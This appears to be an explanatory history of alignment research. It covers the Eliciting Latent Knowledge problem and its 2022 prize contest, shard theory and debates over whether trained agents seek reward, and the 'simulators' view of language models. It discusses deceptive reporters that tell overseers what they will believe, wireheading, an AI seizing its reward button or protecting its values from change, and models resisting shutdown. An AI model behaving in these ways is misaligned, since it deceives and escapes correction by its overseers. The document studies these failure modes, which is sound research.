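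This time the breaker imagines a robber who first rigs the camera to keep showing the diamond, and who will steal it only if nobody can tell. Once the camera is rigged, it is clear that the human will believe the diamond is safe, even if the predictor has not yet computed whether the theft will happen. A reporter can save time by answering "yes" as soon as it finds proof either that the diamond is safe or that a human will think so. If this shortcut ever saves computation in training, the penalty will encourage it.

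A third penalty applied to reporters that work with too many different predictors. Alexander compared it to testing a suspect translator of Chinese with a recording in Japanese, which an honest translator couldn't translate but a fraud would pretend to. Changing how the predictor represents the world should similarly make the direct translator fail but not the human simulator, which needs only the video. The counterexample is a reporter that has memorised what the predictor should look like, gives nonsense answers if anything has changed, and otherwise simulates a human. Memorising the predictor takes little space if its description is short, as with a few physical laws that govern an enormous number of atoms.

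Christiano and colleagues found their counterexample to a plain penalty on computation time less convincing than their others. The penalty might work if people could devise questions that are hard for the human simulator but easy for the direct translator, which can reuse inferences the predictor has already made. They could not rule out that such questions exist. Christiano put the chance that ELK has a worst-case solution at perhaps 50%, and the chance of major progress within a year at 25%.

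### The contest of early 2022

In *Prizes for ELK proposals*, published in January 2022, the Alignment Research Center offered prizes of $5,000 to $50,000 for training strategies proposed by 15 February. A proposal had to survive every counterexample published so far, so that the organisers would need a new assumption to defeat it, but it did not have to solve the problem. The organisers could publish new counterexamples during the contest, and later entries had to handle those too. The top prize was for an idea that the organisers had not considered and that either looked promising enough or took a new idea to defeat.

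Holden Karnofsky wrote in *Consider trying the ELK contest (I am)* (2022) that the contest's main purpose was to find researchers the Alignment Research Center might hire. He entered the contest himself, although he was ineligible for a prize because he sat on the Center's board. According to the Center's *ELK First Round Contest Winners*, his proposals would otherwise have earned $15,000. In that round the organisers judged 30 proposals from 25 people and gave $70,000 to eight of them.

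Some of the ideas developed in public comments. The Alignment Research Center had also given four small prizes to people who made proposals before the contest began. In a comment on the Center's first-round results, one of the four estimated that he would have been half as likely to think of his idea without an earlier comment by Scott Viteri, and suggested that Viteri should get a quarter of the prize. He used the Shapley value, which averages what each person adds over every order in which they could have joined. Viteri adds half the value if he joins second and nothing if he joins first, which averages to a quarter.

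The organisers received 197 proposals, according to the Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* (March 2022). They awarded 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000 and 24 honourable mentions of $1,000, for a total of $274,000. Nobody won the $50,000 prize. The organisers praised the quality of the entries but found that most explored approaches they had already considered.

The largest group of winners proposed rewarding a reporter when its answers help a second AI with a task, such as guessing the predictor's activations. A human simulator's answers add nothing to what the video already shows, so true answers should be more useful. The simplest counterexample is a reporter that hides information in its choice of words. Entrants could block this by allowing only short answers and requiring them to be consistent with each other. But many different stories can fit the same video, so a reporter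 could still hide information in its choice of story, for example by varying its claims about events on the far side of the moon. The organisers accepted that this counterexample needed an extra assumption about the world, so they gave prizes to proposals that they could rebut only with it.

Sam Marks, who won $20,000 in the first round, proposed penalising sudden jumps in a reporter's answers. For example, a series of robbers might put up a fake screen in one second, then half a second, then a quarter, until the tenth is too fast for the camera to catch. The ninth and tenth thefts are nearly identical, and the direct translator reports both. The human simulator reports the first nine, then says the diamond is safe. But to penalise jumps, the training program must measure how similar two situations are using only the predictor's activations. If the predictor stores its information as sentences,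 adding the word "not" barely changes the activations even though it reverses what they say about the world, so the direct translator's answers would jump too.

The other four kinds of prize-winning proposal failed in similar ways:

| Proposal | Why it might favour the direct translator | Published counterexample |
|---|---|---|
| Penalise reporters that read many parts of the predictor | A few activations may be enough to locate the diamond | Even fewer may be enough to tell what a human will believe |
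| Compress the predictor's state until nobody can reconstruct the video from it | The human simulator loses the video it needs | The most compact summary may be a list of what a human would believe |
| Alter the predictor until one answer changes, rerun it, and check that the other answers still make sense | The direct translator's answers depend on the variables that represent the facts | A reporter can treat a small alteration as a signal to simulate a human who is imagining the change |
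| Train a series of reporters for gradually stronger predictors | Small updates may keep an early, honest reporter honest | The predictor may acquire a completely new way of predicting, for which adding a human simulator is simpler |

Entries could still earn an honourable mention if an already published counterexample defeated them. One popular idea was to reward reporters whose answers vary more, because the human simulator gives the same answer whenever two videos look the same. But a bad reporter can earn this reward by using the predictor's activations as random numbers to pick any story that fits the video.

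The contest drew new people into alignment research, though it did not solve the problem. One participant later reviewed the report in the comments on the Alignment Research Center's forum post, recalling weekend retreats about ELK and describing it as one of the main topics of conversation among alignment researchers in Berkeley in January and February 2022. The reviewer guessed that at least 100 people had engaged with it, and quite possibly more than 500. One was a friend of the reviewer who came to Berkeley to work on it and later became a research resident at Anthropic. The reviewer also thought critics might be right that so much attention to one problem reduced independent thinking.

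### Is the worst case the right standard?

The same reviewer found it strange to discard a proposal because of a single counterexample, and thought it more natural to rank proposals by how much each would reduce the chance of a catastrophe. The reviewer also asked what the Center would do if it still had no worst-case solution and very powerful AI were two years away.

Christiano and colleagues had defended the standard in their report because they feared that a method which works on AI of about human ability could fail soon afterwards, with little warning and no time to replace it. They also thought the worst case might be easier to study. A researcher can test many strategies on paper in the time it takes to run one experiment, and can examine problems that current models are too weak to exhibit.

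Machine learning researchers had told Christiano and colleagues that this kind of theory lacks feedback, a complaint similar to the one on the forums about untestable theories. Christiano and colleagues shared much of the concern. They answered that both players can be made to fill in the details of a strategy or counterexample, and that an idea that stays vague under this pressure counts as a failure. This is a stricter test than most forum arguments face, but it can only show that a strategy might fail. The report doesn't estimate how often the situations the breaker describes would arise, so a strategy that loses the game may still work on every model anyone builds.

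Christiano and colleagues also advised people who have to act without a complete solution to train many reporters, using different data and different combinations of the penalties that had failed in the worst case, and to distrust any plan if even one reporter detected tampering. A reporter that fails will probably repeat what a human would believe, so an alarming answer that no human would have given deserves attention. They thought such methods could plausibly work in straightforward cases but expected them to fail for very large models that carry out their own learning process.

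### Is there a fact about what a model knows?

Christiano and colleagues listed signs that a model knows something, but they did not formally define knowledge. The most important sign is a feature of the model's computation that improves its predictions because it reliably tracks a fact in the world. They wrote that "the ultimate arbiter is human judgment" until someone solves the problem.

Christiano and colleagues limited the problem to plain questions with clear answers, which let them avoid the hardest cases. Suppose an AI's model of the world includes viruses, while its human overseers believe that flu comes from miasma, or bad air. If ten guests catch flu at a party, the AI should ideally say that miasma was present, because the pattern the overseers attribute to miasma has a real cause. If someone poisoned the guests, it should not blame miasma. But the overseers' idea of miasma is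 too crude to make such answers clearly right or wrong, so Christiano and colleagues would not accept a case about miasma as a convincing counterexample. The reporter also doesn't have to explain how a robber's equipment works, as long as it doesn't say that the diamond is safe when it is gone. They thought such plain answers might be enough, because people who can tell that they are safe and that nobody is deceiving them can leave harder questions to their wiser future selves.

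A deeper objection, from logic, is that someone with enough freedom to choose what each part of a network stands for can find an interpretation that makes almost any set of answers true. So the correct translation may not be the only one that fits, and it is not obvious what makes it correct. Christiano and colleagues admitted that they could not specify in general what the translation should do, or even why one should exist. They also warned that when the translation is very complex, a reporter could easily "make up" the structure that people hope to find.

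"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" argues that nobody needs a definition of knowledge yet, because every known strategy fails even in cases where it is clear what the model knows. This is reasonable for a researcher looking for failures, but anyone who claimed to have solved the problem would need to say more about what knowledge is.

### An old problem in a new form

Researchers had worked on much of this before. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Yudkowsky co-founded, had long studied ontology identification, the problem of matching the parts of an AI's model of the world with the things people care about. Yudkowsky's article *Look where I'm pointing, not at my finger* had described essentially the same failure as the human simulator. John Wentworth had posed what he called the pointers problem, which Christiano and colleagues considered essentially equivalent.

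They acknowledged all this in an appendix, and wrote that readers who find ELK important should give the institute's researchers significant credit. The Alignment Research Center's version differs in that it concerns models trained by current methods, is limited to plain questions, and assumes perfect labels, while Yudkowsky had concentrated on the mistakes people make when they label data. Another reviewer of the center's post thought that many readers did not realise how old the problem was, but still called the presentation excellent. The post's main additions were the pair of reporters and the long series of proposals and counterexamples, which gave newcomers something definite to work on.

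Some newcomers took ELK for the whole of alignment, or wondered how anyone could safely build such a powerful predictor. The report had described ELK as much narrower than alignment. ELK leaves out, for example, how to make sense of conflicting human values. Christiano and colleagues hoped to use a solution to ELK as one step in a larger plan, in which people would score an AI's possible futures with the help of its honest answers. They believed much of the plan's difficulty lay in this step. Most of the report deals only with mismatches between an AI's model of the world and a human's, and they could not say whether these made up 50% or 5% of the remaining difficulty of ELK.

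They were most excited about asking why a reporter's answers are consistent. The direct translator's answers are consistent because they reflect the structure of the predictor, while the human simulator's are consistent because the simulator searches for a believable story. If a training program could detect this difference, it could reward the first kind of consistency, but they could not say precisely what a "reason" for consistency was. The Alignment Research Center later released *Formalizing the presumption of independence*, a paper about how to make estimates by treating quantities as unrelated until someone finds a connection. The center described this open problem as central to its work on ELK.

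## 2022: Shard theory's account of how reward shapes values

Shard theory is an account of how reward turns into values, both in people and in AI systems. Quintin Pope and colleagues set it out in twelve posts, starting in July 2022. Pope was then a doctoral student at Oregon State University, and Alex Turner, who wrote or co-wrote eleven of the posts, was a postdoctoral researcher at the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) in Berkeley.

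Pope and Turner tried to work out which motives training is likely to produce. Two robots can earn the same reward for picking up litter, one because it wants the floor clean and the other because it wants the reward. The vault problem involves a similar ambiguity, in which two reporters give the same answers in training but work differently inside.

### Does a trained agent want reward?

In *Reward is not the optimization target* (July 2022), Turner rejected the inference that a clever enough reinforcement learning agent would come to want the reward itself, and might seize the machinery that issues it, which alignment researchers call wireheading. Many of them had made this inference, and a standard textbook describes reinforcement learning as learning to maximise a numerical reward.

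His argument starts with the update rule, in which the reward R only scales a change to the parameters. That change makes the agent more or less likely to act the same way in similar situations, but it need not make the agent think about R, let alone want R to be large.

Suppose a person presses a reward button whenever a robot puts litter in a bin. The robot is probably processing information about litter when the reward arrives, so the reward strengthens something like "if there is litter ahead, grab it". Later the robot learns what the button does. If it pressed the button itself, it would become keener on pressing buttons and would collect less litter. A robot that already cares about litter therefore has a reason not to press the button. Pope added that it might still want control of the button, to stop anyone from changing its values.

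Turner acknowledged that reward could become a motive. If someone eats pizza while thinking "this will be so rewarding", the reward may strengthen that thought. But it also strengthens thoughts about the friends at the table and the way to the pizza shop, so he expected a desire for reward to be secondary in most agents.

Training selects agents that get a lot of reward, but Turner argued that this does not favour agents that seek reward over agents that seek something else that reliably goes with it. If an agent gets reward only for reaching a goal, and the goal is the only red object around, training equally favours agents that seek the goal, red things or reward.

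Mathematicians have proved that some learning procedures do end in maximum reward. One is value iteration, which repeatedly updates an estimate V(s) of how good each situation s is:

V(s) ← max over actions a of [r(s, a) + γV(s′)]

Here r is the immediate reward, s′ is the situation the action leads to, and γ is a discount slightly below 1. With γ = 0.99, a reward of 1,000 that lies a hundred steps away is worth about 366 at the start, while staying put and collecting a reward of 1 at every step forever is worth 100. Turner's example was an extremely rewarding drug on the other side of the world. An agent that ran this procedure to the end would travel there and take it. But the guarantee holds only if the agent considers every possible action, and a real agent that learned by trying everything would soon destroy itself.

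Turner has narrowed the essay twice. He first wrote that reward strengthens the computations that came before it. In November 2022 he conceded that this is not true in general, and revised the text to say that reward makes certain kinds of action more likely in certain kinds of situation. In September 2023 he limited the essay to methods that adjust an agent's behaviour directly, without having it learn a model of the consequences. The writer gwern has argued that reward is the target for a broad range of other algorithms, according to *When is reward ever the optimization target* (2024).

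The two sides may sometimes have been talking about different things. After a talk by Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award winner, Turner challenged his claim that reinforcement learning produces reward maximisers, and Bengio disagreed. A commenter suggested that Bengio meant only that the training process searches for behaviour that earns high reward, which is true. Turner was fairly sure Bengio meant that the trained agents themselves are reward maximisers. In his essay, Turner makes a good case that this second claim does not follow from the first, but a weaker case that it is false, because that depends on which thoughts an agent already has when the rewards begin.

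Turner later withdrew his argument that an agent will acquire other values first because it knows nothing about reward early in training. In December 2025 he wrote on his website, TurnTrout, that this overlooked pre-training. A language model is trained on a great deal of text about reward before reinforcement learning begins, so it may already have reward-seeking thoughts for reinforcement learning to strengthen.

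### From a sip of juice to a lasting value

In September 2022, Pope and Turner applied the same reasoning to people in "The shard theory of human values". They assumed that the brain learns most of its circuits from scratch, and that it learns both by predicting what it will sense next and by reinforcement from fairly crude reward circuits that the genome builds in. On their account, reinforcement builds up shards, which are influences that act only in certain contexts.

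Shard theory's main example is a baby who comes to value juice. The baby happens to sip from a pouch while hungry, and an innate circuit responds to the sugar with reward. Credit assignment, the process that determines which computations to strengthen, selects those that led to the sip. At this stage the result is little more than a reflex to reach for a pouch when one is in view.

The baby then learns to keep track of things she cannot see. She turns round to a juice pouch behind her and drinks, and the reward makes her more likely to turn round when she believes there is juice behind her. Her belief can now trigger the behaviour without her seeing the juice.

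Later, when she can imagine several steps ahead, Pope and Turner describe her shards as bidding on plans. The juice shard bids for plans that she expects to lead to juice, and perhaps against plans that don't. If a juice pouch belongs to another child, a shard that grew out of her parents' approval may bid against snatching it, and asking for some satisfies both shards.

The last stage is reflection, which Turner described in a post the following month. People learn to predict their own shards, because otherwise they would keep being wrong about themselves. For example, someone who wants pretzels only when near a bag of them would wrongly expect to walk past the bag on the way out. People who can predict their shards can also see when an action would change what they want. Turner uses this to explain why most people don't wirehead. They already care about other things, such as their dogs,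 and can tell that wireheading would make them stop caring. A taste for juice lasts if it is active when the person thinks about the future and no stronger shard opposes it.

The same process is supposed to produce social values. In an example from CHAI's *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022), a friend's smile triggers reward, which strengthens the thoughts that led to it, such as deciding to spend time with the friend or tell a joke. This creates an influence towards friendship, although the innate circuit responded only to a smile.

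### What the theory denies

Pope and Turner deny that genes specify human values directly. A genome can build a circuit that detects sugar, because taste buds are always wired the same way. Building one that detects thoughts about death is harder, because each person learns the concept at a different time and stores it in different neurons, so the genome has no fixed location to connect a fear to. Turner concluded that many values and biases must come from learning.

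They also deny that evolution is a good model for AI training. Alignment researchers often point out that evolution selected for leaving descendants and produced people who use contraception, and expect AI training to miss its target in the same way. Pope replied that evolution shaped a learning process and some reward circuits rather than training anyone's brain, and that each person's values then grew out of that learning process. The closer comparison to AI training is therefore learning within one human lifetime, which the host of AXRP named as the focus of shard theory when he interviewed Pope in 2023. Turner's essay on reward uses evolution only as a counterexample to the general rule that selecting for something produces agents that want it.

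Finally, they deny that an agent naturally starts out with a single utility function, a consistent ranking of all possible outcomes. An agent with shards may want one thing at home and another at work. Turner still expected a reflective agent to resolve such conflicts and end up with something like a utility function, reached through bargaining among its shards. So the theory differs from the older view mainly over how a utility function arises and what goes into it.

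### Can training produce an AI that cares about diamonds?

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute had long posed the puzzle of how to build an AI that makes as much diamond as possible. Diamond is much easier to define than a good future for humanity, so the puzzle isolates the difficulty of giving an AI any chosen goal. In *A shot at the diamond-alignment problem* (October 2022), Turner told a story in which ordinary training methods produce an AI that makes a great deal of diamond, though not the maximum. The training would count as a success even if the AI killed everyone.

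In the story, developers pre-train a model on data that includes many diamonds and then teach it to control a robot by imitating people. They reward it for approaching diamonds. To keep it from learning to approach anything shiny, they swap in other objects and penalise it for approaching those. They also offer it gambles, penalising it for taking two guaranteed diamonds and rewarding it for taking a 50% chance of five, which is worth 2.5 on average. The tasks grow harder, from walking across a room to chess and mazes, but each one ends with a diamond. Every reward therefore strengthens the diamond shard, while only some rewards strengthen the shards for chess and mazes.

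Eventually the AI understands its own training. It rejects plans that would make it care less about diamonds, because it predicts that they would lead to fewer diamonds. It then settles its internal conflicts in what Turner called a values handshake. For example, suppose it has one shard for seeing diamonds and another for acquiring them. The first might make it stop to look at a nearby diamond and miss the chance to acquire a hundred elsewhere. Collecting the hundred first and looking at the nearby one afterwards serves both shards at least as well, so both push the AI to become an agent that acts this way.

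The same month, Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute criticized the story in *Contra shard theory in the context of the diamond maximizer*. He argued that training focused on diamonds would produce a stupid robot, and that tasks hard enough to make it intelligent would also reward curiosity and efficient use of memory, among other things. Its diamond-related goals would be a jumble of desires for glittering things, stones cut in certain styles and closeness to diamonds. Soares thought that reflecting on these desires could lead the AI to almost any values, and that the world it most preferred would probably contain something other than diamond.

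He used human examples to show how unpredictable reflection can be. Most people could not bring themselves to kill a hundred thousand others one at a time, but some could drop a nuclear bomb. On reflection, they might decide to care about distant victims as much as nearby ones, or to care less about both. The stronger desire does not always win either. Someone who greatly enjoys mocking a rival group but feels slightly uneasy about it may end up siding with the unease.

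Turner replied that his curriculum did include tasks that require thought, and asked why the AI would care about glittering things instead of diamonds, and not about both. He argued that if a strong shard for real diamonds exists when the AI settles its values, it will oppose any settlement that leads to no diamonds. He agreed that the shard might not form properly and that reflection was a "live and legit worry", but thought it was possible to understand how reflection might go wrong. In particular, a shard is at risk if it directly conflicts with other powerful shards, as the enjoyment of mocking a rival group conflicts with kindness. A shard for staples only competes with a diamond shard for materials, which the two can share.

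One commenter proposed a different rule for which shards prevail. The AI would reflect using the shards connected to its planning, so a drive for science or power would have an advantage over a simple attraction to diamonds. The commenter compared this attraction to the urge to eat ice cream on seeing it, which few people would count among their deepest values.

In the comments, a defender of shard theory also asked whether people stop having children as they become more intelligent and powerful, since people too have many separate drives rather than a single wish to spread their genes. A critic answered that better-educated and richer people do have fewer children, often because they prefer to spend on other things, and that birth rates below replacement eventually leave no descendants. The defender replied that Soares's institute predicts an AI that would not care about its intended goal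 at all, whereas few people give up having children altogether. The evidence fits a partial loss of the original goal better than a complete one, though it comes from only one species.

Turner's reply to Soares is persuasive if the AI has a strong shard that picks out real diamonds, but Soares doubted that it would have one. Turner himself listed the formation of that shard among his open questions. He also asked what would happen to an AI's desire to be near diamonds if it thought it was a robot and then discovered that it was running on a server farm.

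*Shard theory alignment requires magic*, a post from January 2023, turned these open questions into a general objection that the approach depends on steps nobody yet knows how to carry out. The post was later retitled to refer to free parameters instead of magic. Developers would have to choose the tasks, the rewards, and whose welfare the AI should learn to care about. The AI need not learn anything about people if the tasks are too simple, and it may settle for poor shortcuts if they are too hard. For example, a beginner who plays chess only against a top engine and gets a reward for every capture may learn to trade pieces without learning to win. The timing of reflection also matters, because an AI that starts protecting its values too early will lock in crude ones, while one that starts too late may already have learned to exploit flaws in the reward.

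Turner answered that he had raised most of these questions himself, and that values might form so reliably that most choices would work. Shard theory would then need no further work, though nobody could yet be confident of this. The critic asked how anyone would find out. Turner agreed that confidence would require more evidence. That concedes the practical point, because developers need to know before they train a powerful system.

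### Objections from genetics and psychology

While Soares and the critic of free parameters were concerned with AI, the evolutionary psychologist Geoffrey Miller objected to shard theory's account of humans. In *The heritability of human values* (October 2022), he called it a relatively "blank slate" view and said decades of research had contradicted it.

Heritability is the share of a trait's variation within a population that is associated with genetic differences. Miller cited a 2015 review of twin studies that covered 17,804 traits and found an average heritability of 0.49. The heritability of political values is about 0.4, and researchers have also found genetic influence on religious belief, moral intuitions and taste in food. Heritability tends to rise with age, and for intelligence it increases from about 20% in infancy to about 80% in adulthood. Miller thought shard theory implied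 that heritability should fall with age, as learning came to matter more than genes. He added that genes build hearts and retinas without having to scan finished ones, so they should be able to build values too.

Pope replied that he had expected genes to explain about half the variation in most traits, including values. He said that reward circuits can differ between people and keep shaping what people learn throughout life. He was not surprised that heritability rises with age, because an untrained AI agent behaves at random, and its behaviour depends more on its reward function the more it trains.

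Steven Byrnes, a researcher who studies how the brain learns, gave the example of Alice, whose reward circuits would make authoritarian arguments appeal to her but who grows up without hearing any. When she hears some as an adult, she finds them convincing, so the genetic influence appears late. Byrnes also pointed out that a person may like a particular chocolate, a particular river and five thousand other things, and nobody thinks there is a gene for each. He would have called these desires, and thought that calling them values had caused some of the confusion.

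The twin studies therefore do not refute shard theory, since genes could produce these results through reward. Miller's comparison with the retina also does not answer the argument about fixed addresses, because genes can build a retina without locating a concept that its owner has not yet learned. But he made a stronger point later in the exchange, that genes can rely on regular features of the world, such as gravity, to help build a complicated mental mechanism. Miller thought calling this learning would be like saying the lungs learn their shape from the air. If many human motives develop this way, Pope and Turner have underestimated how much evolution specified.

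*Shard theory: is it true for humans* (2024) compared the theory with research in psychology and neuroscience. The theory's emphasis on context fits well with conditioning, in which an animal learns to respond to particular cues. But it does not address top-down influences, which may make value learning less local than the theory implies. For example, someone who reads an argument and becomes a vegetarian may stop eating meat at home, in restaurants and at friends' houses all at once, without a separate reward in each place.

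Other readers questioned how much of shard theory was new. One noticed that the bidding resembled a published account of how a lamprey decides what to do, in which brain regions for fleeing, mating and feeding send competing bids to the striatum. This reader took the match as evidence for the theory. A more critical reader thought most of the theory's true claims had already appeared in other research under different names, and that the new names made that research harder to find.

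The objections about humans matter for AI because humans are the theory's main evidence. If human values do not form this way, there is much less reason to expect AI values to. Even if they do, AI values may form differently, because an AI has a different architecture and its developers have advantages that parents lack. Byrnes noted that parents cannot press a reward button in a child's brain or read the child's thoughts to decide when to press it.

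### Was the theory precise enough to be wrong?

David Udell, who worked with Turner's team, wrote in *Shard Theory: An Overview* (August 2022) that the theory makes several predictions about both AI models and humans. Some of these are weak, because other theories make them too. For example, Turner and Pope's account implies that people will obey cruel orders more readily when a man in a lab coat gives them than when a chihuahua is present, because they learned deference around authority figures. Almost any theory of learning implies the same. On heritability, Pope said that shard theory probably rules out only extreme genetic determinism. Turner added that the theory did not need to assume the brain learns mostly from scratch, although he would trust it less without that assumption.

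As one commenter complained, shard theory also offers little explanation of how the simple reflexes it starts with become shards that negotiate like rational agents. An agent with inconsistent habits fits the early stage and an agent with one coherent goal fits the late stage, so neither could count against the theory unless it also predicted when the change should happen. Another critic thought Pope and Turner were still mainly developing a language in which someone might later state a testable theory. That seems a fair description of the 2022 posts, though researchers soon used the language to design experiments on networks that solve mazes.

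In December 2025, Turner described what would prove his claim about reward wrong. After ordinary reinforcement learning, with no instruction to seek reward, a system would have to choose reward over finishing its task more than 70% of the time across varied tasks. It would also have to interfere with the reward signal, for example by deceiving whoever assigns the reward. Cheating on a test alone would not count. He predicted that nobody would publish such a result, but thought it more likely than he had in 2022. His stricter version also required evidence that the system had not just copied stories about misbehaving AI from its training text.

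## 2022–2023: The simulator view of language models and its critics

Shard theory concerns agents that learn from reward, whereas base models learn only from prediction. In 2022, alignment researchers had written little about what this kind of training would produce if it kept improving. The pseudonymous writer janus addressed this question in "Simulators", posted on 2 September 2022 while they worked at Conjecture, an alignment company. They argued that a base model is a rule for continuing text, and that the characters in the text are separate from the rule.

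Janus had spent a long time writing with GPT-3, a base model from OpenAI, sometimes continuing one text for hundreds of pages. GPT-3 wrote some passages of the post. Janus reasoned that if a model's loss keeps falling, the model must eventually learn to predict every pattern in text, including reasoning and planning. They allowed that progress might stop earlier, because some predictions are too hard to learn or because text contains too little information. Still, they thought that prediction might well lead to very capable AI and that researchers had no good name for this kind of AI.

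### Agents, oracles, genies and tools

The names researchers did have were older than the systems. Scott Alexander recounts in *Janus Simulators* that Yudkowsky, Bostrom and other early alignment researchers began work before there were any AIs worth aligning, hoping to give their successors a head start. They speculated about what might motivate a future AI. An agent, for example, might have a built-in goal of stopping global warming and pursue it without further instructions. Janus compared base models with this type and three others:

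| Type | What it does | Why janus thought base models did not fit |
|---|---|---|
| Agent | Acts to achieve a goal | The same model will continue a story for a character with any goal, or for that character's enemy |
| Oracle | Gives true answers to questions | Training favours likely text, including people's mistakes, and a question may lead only to more questions |
| Genie | Carries out a command, then waits for the next | Following instructions is only one of many patterns in text |
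| Tool | Performs one specific task, as Google Maps does | Its developers did not train it for any task more specific than predicting text |

A base model can behave like any of these with the right prompt. For instance, GPT-3 acts much like an oracle if the prompt is a list of correctly answered questions. The philosopher David Chalmers had noticed this soon after GPT-3 came out, and compared the model to a chameleon that can take the shape of many different agents.

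Janus also considered behaviour cloning, in which a network learns a skill by copying someone who has it. This is closer, but the term suggests a single demonstrator, and GPT-3 learned from many writers and can also continue prompts about situations that appear nowhere in its training text.

### How a text moves forward

If s is the text so far, and p(x | s) is the probability that a base model gives to x as the next token, each step in generating text is:

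draw x from p(x | s), then replace s with s + x

Suppose the text is "The detective opened the", and the model gives "door" a probability of 60% and "letter" 10%. If the software draws "letter", every later prediction depends on that word, so the story goes a different way. Repeating this step many times produces what researchers call a rollout.

Janus compared a language model to the laws of physics, which take the state of the world at one moment and give the next state, or the probabilities of several possible next states. The laws stay the same while the things they govern change, and a trained model's parameters likewise stay fixed while the text changes. Janus called the model a simulator, and called anything that appears in the text and develops according to the model's rule a simulacrum. A detective and a storm in the same story are both simulacra. Several simulacra can share a scene,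 and they may vanish when it ends.

The distinction affects how to interpret a model's mistakes. The same laws of physics govern a student who fails an exam and one who passes, so a failure reflects on the student, not the laws. Similarly, a wrong answer from GPT-3 may show only that the prompt led to a character who gets the question wrong. Janus pointed out that testers had raised GPT-3's accuracy on some benchmarks by up to 30% just by changing the order of the examples in the prompt. A test that uses one prompt therefore gives only a lower bound on what the model can do.

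Janus concluded from this that a model would be more likely to solve a hard problem if the prompt began a careful investigation than if it asked for a paper from the future containing the solution. An investigation would leave room to solve the problem in steps, while a finished paper would require the model to produce the answer in the order the paper presents it.

They acknowledged that the comparison with physics is loose. A page of text leaves out almost everything about the situation in which someone wrote it, so the model has to infer the rest from the text.

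### Why prediction was not supposed to reward steering

Bostrom's orthogonality thesis holds that an agent of any intelligence could have almost any goal. Janus proposed a counterpart, the prediction orthogonality thesis, which holds that a model trained only to predict can simulate agents with any goals and any degree of skill, up to the limit of the model's own ability. On this view, a strong model, like a good novelist, can easily write a fool, and it need not share the aims of the villains it writes. The thesis assumes that training produces a network that only predicts, and janus left open whether it would.

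Some people had suggested that such a network might want text to be easy to predict. It could then be expected to steer conversations towards simple topics and to resist being shut down. Janus replied that pre-training gives it no incentive to do so. For example, suppose the next token is equally likely to be A or B, and the text that follows A is much easier to predict. A model that gives each a probability of 50% has an expected loss of about 0.69. A model that favours A, at 90%, has an expected loss of:

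−½ log 0.9 − ½ log 0.1 ≈ 1.20

The second model's higher loss is not offset by lower loss later. The training text is fixed, so the model's prediction for one token does not affect which token comes next. With a logarithmic loss, a model's average loss is always lowest when it gives the true probabilities.

Other kinds of training do reward steering. In a generative adversarial network, one network draws pictures and another is trained to tell them from real ones. Janus described a picture-drawing network that always drew anime characters in poses that hid their hands, because hands are hard to draw and the network controlled what each picture showed. Janus thought a text generator trained this way might subtly avoid topics that would reveal it was not human.

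Even if Janus's argument holds, the text a model produces can be harmful, since a simulated schemer can still write a working plan. The argument also covers only training on a fixed collection of text, not post-training, in which a model earns rewards for text it generates. Kulveit and Hadshar (2023), in *Why Simulator AIs want to be Active Inference AIs*, objected that even a base model affects the world, because people publish its output and later models train on it. They drew on active inference, a theory from neuroscience in which an organism reduces its prediction errors both by improving its predictions and by acting to make them come true. Kulveit, in *Bridging Predictive Minds*, found that language models did not yet have a tight loop between acting and perceiving the effects, but gave reasons why they might develop one.

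In a comment on *Why Simulator AIs want to be Active Inference AIs*, Janus agreed with its translation of their ideas into the terms of active inference, and said they had not known about the theory when they wrote *Simulators*. Janus's argument about incentives still holds for a single round of pre-training, but it does not settle what happens when many generations of models learn partly from each other's text.

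### Prompts without a right answer

Beth Barnes, who then worked on testing language models at the Alignment Research Center, doubted that the simulator view added much to the plainer description of a model as predicting which token would come next in its training data. In *‘simulator’ framing and confusions about LLMs*, she described people who imagined that a powerful enough model could simulate a particular computer, letting a hacker read secrets from the simulation without breaking into the real machine.

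Barnes argued that a text outside the training data has no well-defined right continuation. If someone prompts a model with the description of an expensive experiment that nobody has run, the model may predict results that a person would have made up, since that is a likely way for such a text to exist. The latent knowledge problem is similar because two reporters can agree on all the training data and disagree elsewhere.

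Janus had listed this among the open questions in the original post, noting that many "laws of physics" might fit the same text equally well. One commenter doubted that anyone believed in the simulations as literally as Barnes feared. Another thought the simulator view was still useful against the common mistakes of treating a base model as a single rational agent and dismissing it as a "stochastic parrot" that repeats patterns without understanding.

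Barnes also expected long rollouts to go wrong, because a small mistake leaves the model with a text slightly unlike anything in its training data, which makes further mistakes more likely. A better model might detect that a language model wrote the text, and begin to imitate the older models whose output was in its training data. A commenter agreed, and thought that janus usually guided long texts by choosing between continuations and sometimes editing the prompt. If so, janus's texts of hundreds of pages are weak evidence of what GPT-3 would write on its own.

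Her most technical point was that training shapes what a model computes at each token to help predict later tokens as well as the next one. She had once assumed that these computations served only to predict the next token. For example, suppose a text mentions "Mrs Dalloway" and "Mrs" appears again a page later. When the model processes "Dalloway", it records that the previous word was "Mrs". This record is of little use at that moment, but when the model reaches the second "Mrs", it can look back, find the record and predict "Dalloway".

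Commenters accepted this but thought it barely weakened janus's argument. A model may devote less computation to one prediction to prepare for later ones, but training still doesn't reward it for giving a probability that it could easily improve. Training can therefore produce a model that plans ahead internally without rewarding it for steering the text.

In February 2023 another critic looked for a case that would distinguish the two descriptions. *You’re not a simulation, ’cause you’re hallucinating* gave examples of ChatGPT reviewing nonexistent films in the voices of truthful characters such as Spock from *Star Trek*. The critic argued that a faithful simulation of Spock would say he had never heard of the film. Prediction explains the result better, because people who have not seen a film seldom write about it online. Commenters answered that ChatGPT might be simulating Spock in a world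 where the film exists. One of them admitted that the simulator view could probably be defended this way in nearly every case. This is a serious weakness if the view is meant as a theory, because the view would have been consistent with either answer from Spock.

### Good predictors that write badly

Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research who later worked on AI control, made a different objection in *Two problems with 'Simulators' as a frame*, also in February 2023. He thought the word "simulation" suggested a single world with particular people in it. But a model that reads a news story about the politician John McCain tending bar at a seedy nightclub has to allow for many possible authors and publications. The model he tried seemed to assign about a 90% probability to the story coming from *The Onion*, a satirical newspaper, but it presumably could not identify which of the paper's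 writers wrote it. One commenter replied that they had always taken a simulation to mean a distribution over possible worlds, which narrows as the text goes on. Greenblatt agreed that janus meant this, but thought people don't normally use the word that way.

He also showed that a model can predict text well and still generate it badly. For example, a good model could be modified to give a probability of 1% at every step to a new token that never occurs in real text, with the other probabilities scaled down to make room. The loss would rise by only −log 0.99, or about 0.01 per token. But the chance of generating 1,000 tokens without producing the new one would be 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.00004. Once the new token appeared, the model could generate anything without affecting its loss, because no training text contains that token.

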